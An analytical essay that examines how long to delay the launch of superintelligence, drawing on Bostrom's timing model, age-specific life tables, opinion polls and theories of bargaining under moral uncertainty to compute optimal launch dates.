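Others think that ten years is too short. A contributor to *AI 2040* from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, would rather restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve slowly, and thinks that in many cases this would buy 15 to 30 years. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement wrote that we could be further from knowing how to align AI than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and wanted to use the time to raise human intelligence so that more capable people could take over the work on alignment. One of the scenario's authors replied that a large increase in intelligence across the whole population was very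 unlikely even in 60 years, and that enhanced people might build superintelligence sooner.

I don't know how anyone would estimate the Greeks' rate of progress towards the moon. But if the comparison is right, studying the finished system for 16 months would be like giving them a rocket.

Institutions may also need more time than engineers. Forethought, a research group, argues in *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* that if AGI arrives later, people have more time to improve their strategic and conceptual understanding. AI would probably also advance more slowly when it did take off, making it easier for institutions to respond well. A model in which delay improves only the safety of the system leaves out these benefits.

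Outside scrutiny, as well as more time, can help institutions. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats good decisions about safety as the main purpose of a slowdown. It suggests that several years of delay might be worth giving up for a system that gives outside auditors and rival companies deep access to test each company's models. On that view, a short pause under close scrutiny could improve safety more than a long pause without it.

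Another commenter on *AI 2040* warned that if researchers can still publish freely during a pause, somebody may discover a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would then stop working, and the later years of the pause might raise the risk instead of lowering it.

### How weak the evidence is

Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress that all these calculations depend on. AI capabilities are much easier to track. Kokotajlo's forecasts, for example, rely on data from the testing organisation METR about the length of coding tasks that AI can complete alone. There is no comparable data on the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone, because nobody has launched one. Researchers can count how often today's models deceive their users, but they can only guess how far a drop in that number would lower the risk at launch.

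Bostrom does not claim to know the rate of safety progress. He tries values from zero to 99% a year, describes some of them as perhaps unrealistically extreme, and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. With a 20% initial risk, the first year of delay removes 0.2 points if progress is 1% a year and 10 points if it is 50%. At the slower rate, the twentieth year removes almost as much risk as the first, so one can no longer argue for ending a pause after ten years on the grounds that most of the benefit has already arrived.

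Delay may leave some of the risk unchanged. If half of the initial 20% came from things that safety research can't reduce, such as reckless rivals, each year of delay would reduce the risk by half as much. Launching immediately would then be best for people alive today, even though the initial risk would still be 20%.

Progress could also arrive late. If safety work achieved nothing for twenty years and then a breakthrough in theory cut the risk from 20% to 2%, a ten-year pause would be worse than no pause on both views. Each living person's expected life would fall from 1,120 years to about 880, and humanity's chance of success from 80% to 79%.

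## Which present people would gain from waiting?

The person-affecting dates so far are for an average person with 40 years left to live. Few people are close to that average, and the best date depends heavily on how long someone has left. Suppose launching today carries a 50% risk and safety progress is 10% a year. The formula then gives a best wait of 9.4 years for someone with 40 years left, 12.7 years for someone with 60, 4.3 years for someone with 20, and about four months for someone with 10. For someone with five years left, the best launch date is today.

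### The best delay at different ages

These figures understate how long young people should wait, because the formula holds each person's chance of dying constant from year to year. For someone with 60 years left, that chance is 1.7%. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts a 20-year-old American man's chance of dying within a year at only 0.1%. Most of his risk of dying is decades away, so waiting now carries little risk for him.

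The next table replaces the constant death rate with American rates, which rise with age. It still assumes 10% safety progress and 1,400 years for everyone who lives to see a successful launch. The delays are approximate.

| Age today | Years left without superintelligence | Best delay, 50% initial risk | Best delay, 20% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.7 | 28 years | 23 years |
| 40 | 41.0 | 19 years | 15 years |
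| 65 | 19.7 | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80 | 9.4 | 3 years | None |
| 90 | 4.6 | None | None |

A 20-year-old has about a 95% chance of living another 28 years, and by then the risk at launch has dropped from 50% to under 3%. Fewer than one in five 65-year-olds will live that long.

With a 20% risk, the longtermist in the standard example wants to wait 29 years. A 20-year-old who cares only about living as long as possible wants to wait 23 years, so the two could easily compromise. The main opponents of a long delay are people over about 75, who would do best with an immediate launch.

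Half the world's population is under about 31, and at American death rates, the best delay for a 30-year-old in the standard example is about 19 years. If everyone alive voted purely out of self-interest, the winning date might therefore be much later than the one that gives humanity the most total years of life. The two dates differ because old people have more at stake. Waiting 19 years instead of launching today would give a 20-year-old about 230 more expected years of life but cut an 80-year-old's expected remaining years from 1,120 to about 80.

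### Illness and poverty

Illness has the same effect as age. A 30-year-old whose disease will probably kill her within five years has as little reason to wait as a 90-year-old.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* extends this argument to people who are poor or miserable. Bostrom argues that they have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, so they should accept a higher risk than people who are comfortable. In his basic model, though, the quality of life after the launch has little effect on the best launch date. If life after the launch were ten times as good as life now, instead of equally good, someone with 40 years left would want the launch only three months sooner, because the prospect of 1,400 years of life already dominates the calculation. Quality matters more to people who discount the future. For someone who discounts it at 3% a year and faces a 50%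 risk, doubling the quality of life after the launch brings the best date forward by more than four years.

Poor people also tend to die younger, and life expectancy differs by race. Arias and colleagues estimate that 40-year-old Americans will live another 46.9 years on average if they are Asian and another 35.9 if they are American Indian or Alaska Native. With a 50% risk and each group's own death rates, the best delay is about 24 years for the first group and 15 for the second.

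Comparing countries is harder, because poor countries have younger populations. Bostrom says that people in rich countries still have more years left on average. He cites demographers but gives no averages, and his own shortcut for estimating years left, life expectancy at birth minus median age, suggests the opposite. It gives about 42 years for the world before rounding, but 40 for the United States, where life expectancy is 79 and the median age is about 39. The shortcut also understates the years left in countries where many babies die, because people who survive infancy can expect to live past the life expectancy at birth. The poor may well want an earlier date than richer people of the same age, but that doesn't mean people in poor countries want an earlier date, on average, than people in rich ones.

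### Does priority for the worse off shorten the delay?

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom concludes that they should probably want superintelligence sooner than people who weigh everyone's interests equally do, because the worse off have less to lose and the old and sick may not live until the odds improve. But this depends on who counts as worse off, and he considers four ways of factoring in length of life.

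One way to measure how badly off people are is by how many years they have left. On this measure the old are badly off, since they will soon fall ill and die, so giving extra weight to their interests favors developing AI sooner.

Counting the years a person has already lived favors the young instead, because an 80-year-old has had far more life than a child. Bostrom rejects this measure with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less. That seems right, but the example works because both patients would otherwise die at the same age, which isn't the case in most real choices between the young and the old.

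His preferred replacement is total lifespan, which treats those two patients alike. Whether this measure favors the old depends on how much medicine improves without superintelligence. At 2024 death rates, American life tables imply that a 20-year-old will live to 79.7 on average, a 65-year-old to 84.7 and an 80-year-old to 89.4, since older people have already survived the risks that kill some people early. The young therefore have shorter expected lives, and giving them priority lengthens the delay. Bostrom gets the opposite result for rich countries by assuming that medicine keeps improving without superintelligence, so that people around 80 end up with the shortest lives. For that to happen, today's 40-year-olds, who can expect to reach 81 at current rates, would have to gain more than eight years from medical progress. They might, but it is a little awkward for a case for haste to rely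 on rapid medical progress without AI. He leaves the question open for poor countries because of their high infant mortality.

Another problem with ranking people by how long they would live without superintelligence is that the launch itself can change who has the shortest life. If it fails, a 20-year-old dies at 20, whereas an 80-year-old who dies during a nine-year wait has had at least 80 years. A prioritarian who cares about how lives actually turn out would be especially concerned to prevent the 20-year-old's death. Bostrom could reply that a successful launch would give the 20-year-old many centuries of life, and a prioritarian who gives the worse off only a little extra weight might still accept the risk.

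Bostrom calls the last measure the "full cup". On this view it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little, as if a life were a cup that cannot hold any more. An American aged 20 can already expect to live about 47 of the 50 years before turning 70. If only those years count, she should refuse to launch today at any risk above about 4%, even if the alternative is never launching. The limit is about 96% if all her years count. The 4% limit would rise if life were better after the launch, to about 52% if it were twice as good. Old people have little to lose from the launch and only a better quality of life to gain. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best delay significantly longer.

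He rejects it because he thinks people confuse old age with the things that now accompany it, such as pain, loneliness and failing health, which superintelligence is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people deciding on their behalf underestimated how much they wanted to live, and patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less time.

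The study is good evidence that people over 70 value their lives. It doesn't show that an 80-year-old has as strong a claim to more years as a 20-year-old has to reach 70. Medical ethicists call the view that the 20-year-old's claim is stronger "fair innings". Bostrom distinguishes this view from the full cup in a footnote, but his argument against the full cup doesn't refute it. Someone could agree that the 80-year-old would love another century and still refuse to risk the 20-year-old's next fifty years to provide it.

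So only the first measure clearly supports an earlier launch. Total lifespan could go either way, and the other two favor waiting.

### Families, modest ambitions and unequal access

Old people often care more about their grandchildren than about their own remaining years. In the model, affection between the generations leads a family to agree on a date closer to the one its oldest member wants, whereas Bostrom expects it simply to cancel out. With a 50% risk, an 80-year-old who valued her 20-year-old grandson's years as much as her own would wait about six years instead of three. If he valued her years equally, he would also choose six, instead of 28, because she loses so much from a few years of waiting that it outweighs most of what he gains from extra safety.

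This assumes that each of them cares only about how long the other lives. People may also want their family to continue. A grandmother who dies during a delay leaves descendants, but a failed launch kills them as well. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that for purely selfish people, the chance of their own death and the chance of human extinction have the same effect on how impatient they are. For people who care about their descendants, having children partly makes up for their own death but not for extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that people may therefore accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity would accept of extinction. An 80-year-old who wants her family to continue has a reason to wait that is separate from her own life expectancy.

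Some people would not want to live 1,400 years. Doubts about very long lives predate the current argument about AI. Cato Unbound's *Eros and Thanatos* (2007), a reply to the life-extension campaigner Aubrey de Grey, expresses a worry about living "under the reign of the self-preoccupied baby-boomers forever".

People who wanted less from superintelligence would be more cautious at every age, but the young would still be the most cautious. If everyone wanted only to stay healthy until 100, a 20-year-old choosing between launching today and never launching should accept a risk of up to 23%, a 65-year-old up to 43% and an 80-year-old up to 53%.

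The argument about poverty also assumes that poor people would receive the new treatments. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, but he does not analyze this. If someone with 40 years left has only a one-in-ten chance of being treated after a successful launch, their best delay at a 50% risk is 11.5 years instead of 9.4. Someone with no chance of treatment gains no years of life from the launch and, on this measure, should never accept any risk from it. The poor therefore have the strongest reason to want an early launch only if somebody can credibly promise them a share of the benefits.

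### Do older people want faster AI?

American polls show little sign that older people are noticeably keener on fast AI development, as they would be if they followed the self-interest that these models calculate. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of over 5,000 adults, conducted in February, in which between 61% and 65% of every age group said that AI was advancing too quickly.

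Other polls find differences between age groups, but not all in the same direction. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in the AP's own account of the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60, which is the pattern self-interest predicts.

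At least three polls suggest instead that older adults are more concerned than younger adults about the pace of AI development. In a survey by YouGov (2026), 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast. In an Axios Harris poll reported in AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), 91% of Baby Boomers and 74% of Generation Z agreed that companies should take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time.

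Bostrom anticipates that stated opinions might not match his calculations. He points out that age groups may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards, that people care about their relatives and about future generations, and that some misjudge their own interests. The Pew results fit the first explanation, since people who don't expect AI to benefit them have little reason to want it sooner. Only 17% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to affect them personally for the better over the next 20 years, and 29% were not sure.

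The questions were also about AI in general, which most people know as chatbots and a threat to jobs. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the AP that he worried most about losing his work to self-driving trucks. None of these polls asked people how many years they would wait for a safer launch if an early one might add centuries to their lives. Their answers could be very different, although older people might still put their grandchildren first. For now, anyone who calls for an early launch on behalf of older people is relying on a calculation of their interests, because most older people say that AI is already moving too fast.

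## How can one decision-maker give weight to both views?

A minister deciding how fast AI should develop might be 60% confident that only living people count and 40% confident that future people count too. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and she may have to act before she can resolve it. In the standard example, the methods they propose for handling it give launch dates from 8 months to almost 29 years away.

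*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates the choice of method with a diner named Kira, who can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She is 40% confident that only human welfare matters, which favors the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30% to a view that counts pigs but not clams, 10% to a view that counts all animals and 20% to a flat ban on pork. If she follows her likeliest view, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance. Newberry and Ord think that a method sensitive to how much is at stake under each view would probably favor the curry, which isn't strongly objectionable under any of the views.

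### Following the likelier view

The simplest method is to act on whichever view seems more likely. The minister, who has 60% confidence in the person-affecting view, would then launch after 8 months. If her confidence fell to 49%, she would wait 29 years.

The answer also depends on how the minister counts views. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it, and 10% sure of egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%, so under this method the person should follow egoism. The minister could have the same problem if her 60% were split evenly between versions of the person-affecting view that discount the future at 1.5%, 3% and 5% a year. Each would have 20%, and the longtermist view would win with 40%.

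The minister could instead pick the date most likely to be right, as Kira did with the linguine. This would help if the three versions agreed on a date, but they favor delays of 1.7, 2.6 and 3.8 years. She would still choose the longtermist's 29 years, even though she thinks there is a 60% chance that the best date is less than four years away.

### Expected moral value and the common scale

The most popular method among philosophers treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The decision-maker multiplies each option's value under each view by the probability that the view is correct, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. This requires a common scale, because expected years of life can't be added directly to humanity's chance of success.

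Both views value years of good life, so a common scale may seem easy to find. Suppose a good future would contain 100 trillion people who each live for 80 years. That is a million years of life for every person alive today, compared with 1,121 at best on the person-affecting view. Someone with only 1% confidence in the longtermist view would then launch after about 19 years. If the future were a thousand times larger, they would launch within a week of the longtermist's ideal date.

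In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) calls this kind of result fanatical. He imagines a donor who is 60% confident in a utilitarian view that prioritises reducing existential risk and 40% confident in a person-affecting view that prioritises reducing poverty. Maximising expected value sends all the donor's money to existential risk, and would still do so if the donor's confidence in the utilitarian view fell to 1%. Defenders answer that ordinary decision theory also lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate. Plant replies that it seems worth spending money on a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives, but wrong to spend it on converting someone to a religion that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, even if that religion values a saved soul as highly as a billion lives. Many people will share this intuition, although it may partly reflect doubt that the value of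 a soul can be quantified.

If the launch moves from 8 months to 29 years, each living person loses 429 expected years and humanity's chance of success rises by 15 percentage points. Another way to build the scale, called "structural," is to treat that loss and that gain as equally important, so the size of the future no longer matters. A planner equally confident in both views would then launch after about 10.6 years. The minister, with 60% confidence in the person-affecting view and 40% in the longtermist view, would launch after about 8 years, and someone with the reverse split after about 13.

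The result can still depend on options that nobody wants. If the scale also covers never launching, which is the worst option on both views, the range widens to 1,081 years for the living and 96 points for the longtermist. The planner with equal confidence in both views would then launch after 5.6 years instead of 10.6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a similar problem for a grant-maker who receives a plan to research migraines by injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals. He would never fund it, but including it could change how he ranks the serious applications. They propose measuring the range only over the Pareto frontier, the options that cannot be improved on for one view without making things worse for another. Here, the frontier runs from launching after 8 months to launching after 29 years.

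### A parliament of moral views

The idea of a moral parliament comes from *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009), a blog post about work with Toby Ord. The decision-maker imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, then vote, and the decision-maker acts on the result. For example, someone who is 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in utilitarianism might give part of their income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

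With ordinary majority voting, the minister's 60 person-affecting delegates would set the date at 8 months and have no reason to negotiate with the other 40. Bostrom has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. The majority then has a reason to offer a compromise, because it believes there is a 40% chance of a 29-year wait. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so the minister never has to act on a lottery. Newberry and Ord keep this arrangement and call the imagined lottery "proportional chances voting". They note that real politicians would soon notice the deception, but that imaginary delegates can be assumed not to.

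A majority vote among three views can produce a cycle in which option A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the outcome depends on which pair comes to a vote. This problem largely doesn't arise for launch dates. In the standard example, a date ranks lower on each view the further it falls before or after that view's ideal date, so there is always a date that no other date can beat in a majority vote.

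The rules of negotiation are harder to specify. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong post, quotes Bostrom's admission that the model had no rule for setting the agenda and no full account of how to rule out blackmail. For instance, longtermist delegates might threaten to vote for a permanent ban unless the others accepted a thirty-year delay, even though the longtermists themselves would consider a ban a disaster.

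### Bargaining with credences as weights

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and keep the bargaining. Their model has four ingredients:

- a set of options, including lotteries between them
- a function u for each view, which gives the value of every option and ranks lotteries by their average value
- a credence p for each view, meaning the probability that the decision-maker gives it
- a disagreement point d, which is what each view would get if bargaining failed

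The model chooses the option that maximises the weighted Nash product, which for two views is

(u1 − d1)^p1 · (u2 − d2)^p2

For the launch date, u1 is the expected years for each living person, E(t), and u2 is humanity's chance of success, L(t). Each bracket measures how much a view gains over the disagreement point, which is the outcome if there is no deal, and its exponent gives a more likely view more influence. Because the negotiation is only a metaphor, it has no obvious disagreement point. The decision-maker has to choose one, and the date can depend heavily on that choice.

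The unweighted version, without the exponents, comes from the mathematician John Nash, who showed in 1950 that only one rule meets four conditions. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, set them out:

- Changing the units in which a party measures its gains should not change the result.
- No other option should be better for one party and at least as good for everyone else.
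- Parties in identical positions should do equally well.
- Removing an option that would not have been chosen should make no difference.

The weighted version relaxes the third condition, since a view with 90% credence should have more influence than one with 10%. The fourth condition is the most disputed. If a 29-year delay became impossible, for example, a longtermist might reasonably expect less from the bargain, even if the agreed date was still available.

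The first condition stops large numbers from deciding the date on their own. Suppose the longtermist view has a credence of 50% and its advocate multiplies all its values by a trillion. The view's gain over the disagreement point becomes a trillion times larger for every date, so the Nash product becomes a million times larger for every date, and the best date stays the same. Adding a constant to all the values makes no difference either, because subtracting the disagreement point cancels it. An advocate can gain influence only by making the view more credible, or by showing that some differences between dates matter more on that view than others do.

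The model also avoids the problem of counting views. Three identical versions of a view, each with 20% credence, together contribute x^0.2 · x^0.2 · x^0.2, which equals the x^0.6 of a single view with 60% credence. The minister's three discount rates lead to slightly different values, so treating them as separate views would change her date, but the longtermist view would not win as a result.

The Nash product tends to favor compromises. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which one option is worth 1 to the first view and 0 to the second, another is the reverse, and a third is worth 0.7 to both. If failing to reach a deal is worth 0 to both views, the model picks the third option whenever the decision-maker's credence in each view is between 30% and 70%.

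### Bargaining against a common scale

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compared bargaining with expected value on a structural scale and found that the two behave much alike. In a 2019 draft, they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected value. By the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they left open which was better.

Launch dates show why the choice is hard. Suppose the disagreement point gives each view what it would get on the other's ideal date. If the planner is equally confident in both views, bargaining and the structural scale lead to the same date, about 10.6 years. With 90% confidence in the person-affecting view, the structural scale gives 2.3 years and bargaining gives 4.4. With 90% confidence in the longtermist view, the structural scale gives 24 years and bargaining gives 19. Bargaining stays closer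 to the middle because maximising the Nash product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. The first gains above the disagreement point therefore count most, so the method tends not to leave even an unlikely view with almost nothing.

Newberry and Ord see this as an advantage of compromise-seeking methods, since choosing by expected value tends to lead to extremes. That is true for a donor whose every pound does equal good, but less so for launch dates. A small move away from either view's ideal date loses little by that view's standards, so choosing by expected value also leads to an intermediate date, as long as the scale used to compare the views gives both substantial weight.

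Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less impressed by the caution of the bargaining approach. They describe a philanthropist who is unsure whether to fund poverty relief or animal welfare and wants to split his money. Their model can recommend a split, but it rates a weighted coin toss for the whole sum as equally good, and few people who want to split their donations would accept that. The method hedges against picking the wrong moral view but gives no extra weight to avoiding ordinary risk. A 10% chance that everyone dies matters only through its effect on the average value of the outcomes under each view, so a bargain between moral views is not in itself protection against a dangerous launch.

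Bargaining offers more protection from fanaticism. A view with 1% credence usually has little influence, however high the stakes are according to that view. It can still determine the outcome if having no deal would be terrible by the likelier view's standards and only slightly bad by the unlikely one's, because the likelier view then has a very weak bargaining position.

Expected value handles moral learning better than bargaining does. A planner might want a longer pause partly to find out which view is right. But the parties in a moral bargain are each certain of their own view, so they see no value in further study except as a way to gain influence. Plant, who otherwise prefers bargaining, lists this as an open problem and suggests adding some undecided parties.

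### One bargain or many?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection is about how many decisions to settle at once. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She is equally confident in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favors killing the one and gives much more weight to reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favors giving to the homeless and gives much more weight to not killing. The table shows the value of each combination of choices under each view.

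| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian view | Common-sense view |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the two choices separately, the two equally credible views conflict on each one, and under the model she should toss a coin both times. The average result is worth zero on each view. If she treats them as one choice, she can trade between the views by letting the two die and giving the money to reducing extinction risk. This combination is worth 9 on both views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the separate choices "small worlds" and the combined one a "grand world". Maximising expected value gives the same answer either way, provided the value of one choice doesn't depend on the other.

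The agreed pace of AI also depends on which other issues are part of the bargain. Suppose a government bargains between the two views over the launch date alone and arrives at ten years. If the bargain also covered pensions, housing and hospital spending, the longtermist side, which cares relatively little about those, could concede them in return for a later launch. The launch could instead move earlier if the person-affecting side cared more about pace, relative to the other issues, than the longtermist side did.

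A grand bargain might move the launch date less than Jenny's case suggests, because the date may be the most important issue on both views. On the person-affecting view, better pensions would hardly make up for missing the centuries of life that a successful launch might bring. The longtermist side would have more to offer if some of its concessions helped people survive until the launch.

A single bargain over every decision a person or government will make is too complicated to carry out, but narrower bargains can produce a series of choices that is worse, according to every view, than some other series. Newberry and Ord, who describe this dilemma, recommend using common sense to set the scope. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose the firmer rule of including every plan that the decision-maker can decide on now. Under this rule, Jenny should include both her choices in one bargain, because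 she can easily decide on them together.

The rule works less well for a government, because whether it can decide two things together depends partly on how it drafts its bills. Two ministers with the same moral views and the same facts could end up with different launch dates if one put AI and hospitals in a single bill and the other put them in separate bills.

### Splitting a budget when the date cannot be split

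Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition that someone with 60% confidence in a moral view should spend 60% of their resources as that view recommends. They imagine a donor, Jane, who can't decide between deworming pills for distant children and soup kitchens nearby, and they think she should fund both in proportion to her credences. Their "moral marketplace" treats each view as the owner of its share. If the owners can't agree on a better deal, each spends its own share as it likes. Because credences already determine the size of each share, Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted Nash product to choose between possible deals.

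Splitting money between the views can be wasteful when they favor opposite outcomes. In another of their cases, Jane is torn between a view on which more births would be better and one on which fewer would be. Spending half her money on fertility treatment and half on contraception would achieve nothing on either view. Malaria nets are fairly good on both views, so the two owners agree to spend everything on those. A donor who gave half her money to a campaign for faster AI and half to a campaign for a pause would be making a similar mistake. Safety research would probably be a better compromise, since a lower risk at launch is good on both views.

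A government can divide its research budget in this way, but it can't launch 60% of a superintelligence after 8 months and the other 40% after 29 years. For choices like this, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a lottery in which each view's chance of winning equals the decision-maker's credence in it. The winning view would determine the outcome, but the views are treated as bargainers who can agree before the draw on what to do whichever wins. The table compares a draw between equally credible views with some fixed launch dates in the standard example.

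| Launch policy | Expected years for each living person | Chance that humanity gets safe superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 8 months or 29 years | 906 | 0.888 |
| Fixed date of 6 years | 1,082 | 0.888 |
| Fixed date of 10 years | 1,023 | 0.921 |
| Fixed date of 16 years | 917 | 0.948 |

On both views, any fixed date between about 6 and 16½ years is better than the draw, so neither gives the planner a reason to leave the date to chance. If the planner were 75% confident in the person-affecting view, the range would be about 3 to 10½ years. The launch date cannot be divided between the views, but moving it by a month or a year at a time is enough for a compromise.

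This compromise depends on steady safety progress. If all the progress came in one breakthrough twenty years from now, the only sensible launch dates would be today and the day of the breakthrough. No date in between would work as a compromise, and the minister would be left with a random draw that had a 60% chance of an immediate launch.

Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether anyone should act on such a draw. In their example, a runaway trolley will kill two people unless someone pushes a third person in front of it. One of the three finds it plausible that an agent with 10% confidence in the view that favors pushing should have a 10% chance of pushing, and another finds this wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to take whichever option the draw would most probably select. This rules out deciding the fate of humanity by lottery, but it makes the choice depend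 on which view has more than half of the minister's confidence. At 60% confidence in the view that favors launching, she would launch at once, at a 20% risk, whereas at 49% she would wait twenty years.

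## What happens if there is no agreement, and how does that set the date?

Two negotiators who accept every number in the standard example and agree on how to bargain could still settle on a delay of 11 months or 29 years, depending on what each would get if the talks failed (the disagreement point). The more a negotiator would lose without a deal, the worse the terms they will accept.

### Four dates from one rule

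Suppose two negotiators have equal weight, one representing people alive today and the other the longtermist view. They use the Nash solution, which maximises the product of their gains. The first negotiator's gain is measured in expected years for each living person, E(t), and the second's in humanity's chance of safe superintelligence, L(t). The table gives the result for four disagreement points. The calculations here and below are this reference's own illustration.

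| If the talks fail | Expected years for each living person without a deal | Humanity's chance of success without a deal | Agreed delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate launch | 1,120 | 0.800 | 11 months | 18.2% |
| Permanent ban | 40 | 0 | 5.8 years | 10.9% |
| Coin toss between the two ideal dates | 906 | 0.888 | 10.6 years | 6.5% |
| The longtermist's ideal date | 692 | 0.962 | 29 years | 0.9% |

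The permanent ban is the easiest case to check by hand. Without a deal, living people have their ordinary 40 years and humanity never gets superintelligence, so the negotiators maximise

(E(t) − 40) · L(t)

After 5.8 years, the risk at launch is 0.2 × 0.9^5.8, or 10.9%, and a living person has an 86.5% chance of still being alive. The two payoffs are

E(5.8) = (1 − 0.8650)/0.025 + 0.8650 × 0.8914 × 1,400 ≈ 1,085

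L(5.8) = e^(−0.001 × 5.8) × 0.8914 ≈ 0.886

and the product of the gains is 1,045 × 0.886, or about 926. It would be 864 for an immediate launch, 921 after four years, 920 after eight and 905 after ten. At 5.8 years, waiting another year would cut the living people's gain by about 1.2% and raise the longtermist's by the same proportion, so neither direction improves the product. Any date between four and eight years comes within 1% of the best score, so "about six years" is as precise as the answer deserves to be.

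If the alternative to a deal is an immediate launch, each living person already has a life expectancy of 1,120 years and could get at most 1,121. The living would reject any delay longer than about 16 months because an immediate launch would be better for them, so no bargaining rule could produce a longer delay unless the longtermist offered something besides the date. The agreed delay of 11 months gives each living person about nine more months of expected life and raises humanity's chance of success by 1.7 percentage points.

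In the last row, the longtermist can insist on waiting 29 years. Every other date is worse on the longtermist view than having no deal, so there is nothing to negotiate. Credences make no difference, so even a minister with only 1% confidence in the longtermist view would wait 29 years if she used this disagreement point. If the person-affecting side could insist on its own ideal instead, the wait would be 8 months.

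If failure to agree means a permanent ban, the worst outcome for both sides, the agreed launch date is earlier than if it means a coin toss. With a ban as the alternative, both sides gain enormously from almost any launch date, and the Nash solution depends on proportional changes in those gains. Moving the launch from 8 months to 29 years raises the longtermist's gain by only 18% but cuts the living people's gain by 40%, so the living have more influence on the date. With a coin toss, the gains are much smaller and the two sides' positions are nearly symmetrical. Each side ends up about three quarters of the way from what it would get on the other's ideal date to what it would get on its own.

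### What if the alternative is uncertain?

A real failure to agree would rarely lead to one of these outcomes for certain. The next table varies the alternatives.

| If the talks fail | Agreed delay |
|---|---|
| 90% chance of immediate launch, 10% chance of permanent ban | 3.8 years |
| Even chance of immediate launch or permanent ban | 5.4 years |
| Immediate launch, with the risk raised to 30% by a careless race | 4.1 years |
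| Permanent ban that keeps half of long-run value | 9.4 years |
| Permanent ban that keeps 90% of long-run value | 21 years |

If living people think there is a 10% chance that failed talks will lead to a ban, they should accept a delay of nearly four years instead of 11 months. They should also accept a longer delay if the alternative is a more dangerous race. If an agreement would keep the risk at 20% but racing developers would cut corners and raise it to 30%, an immediate launch without a deal would be worth only 980 years to each living person, so they would lose less by agreeing to wait.

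The longtermist's bargaining position depends on how bad a ban would be. Binder's model gives a ban no value, but a later generation might lift a supposedly permanent ban once the technology was safe. If there were an even chance of that happening after everyone now alive had died, the ban would preserve half of long-run value, and the agreed delay would rise from about 6 years to about 9½. If a ban preserved more than about 96% of that value, the longtermist would prefer it to every launch date and there would be no deal.

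How long living people would live under a ban has much less effect on the agreed delay. If ordinary medicine gave them 100 years instead of 40, the delay would drop only from 5.8 years to 5.6, because both 40 and 100 are small compared with the roughly thousand years a successful launch offers.

All these results use the standard example's death rate of 2.5% a year, about three times the current rate. At 1% a year, the four dates in the first table become roughly 11, 14, 17 and 29 years. The living would then want to wait about nine years for their own sake, so even an immediate launch would be a poor alternative for them. The choice of disagreement point still matters, but most of the gap between 11 months and 6 years comes from a death rate that is too high for short delays.

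### Which disagreement point should they use?

Negotiators representing real groups can try to predict what would happen without a deal, but a minister weighing two moral views has no such fact to discover. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for the no-agreement outcome in her case and find none of them uniquely compelling.

One disagreement point is the "random dictator", the same credence-weighted lottery that Kaczmarek and colleagues use for choices that cannot be divided. With equal credences, it is the coin toss in the first table. It gives both views a fair chance at the start, and any deal they accept must be better than the lottery on both views. It also requires no prediction about politics. But nobody plans to settle the launch date by lottery, so a government using it would be measuring gains relative to an event that will never happen. The rule also gives no answer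 when several dates are equally good favourites on one view. For example, a longtermist might not care about the exact date as long as the risk was below 1%.

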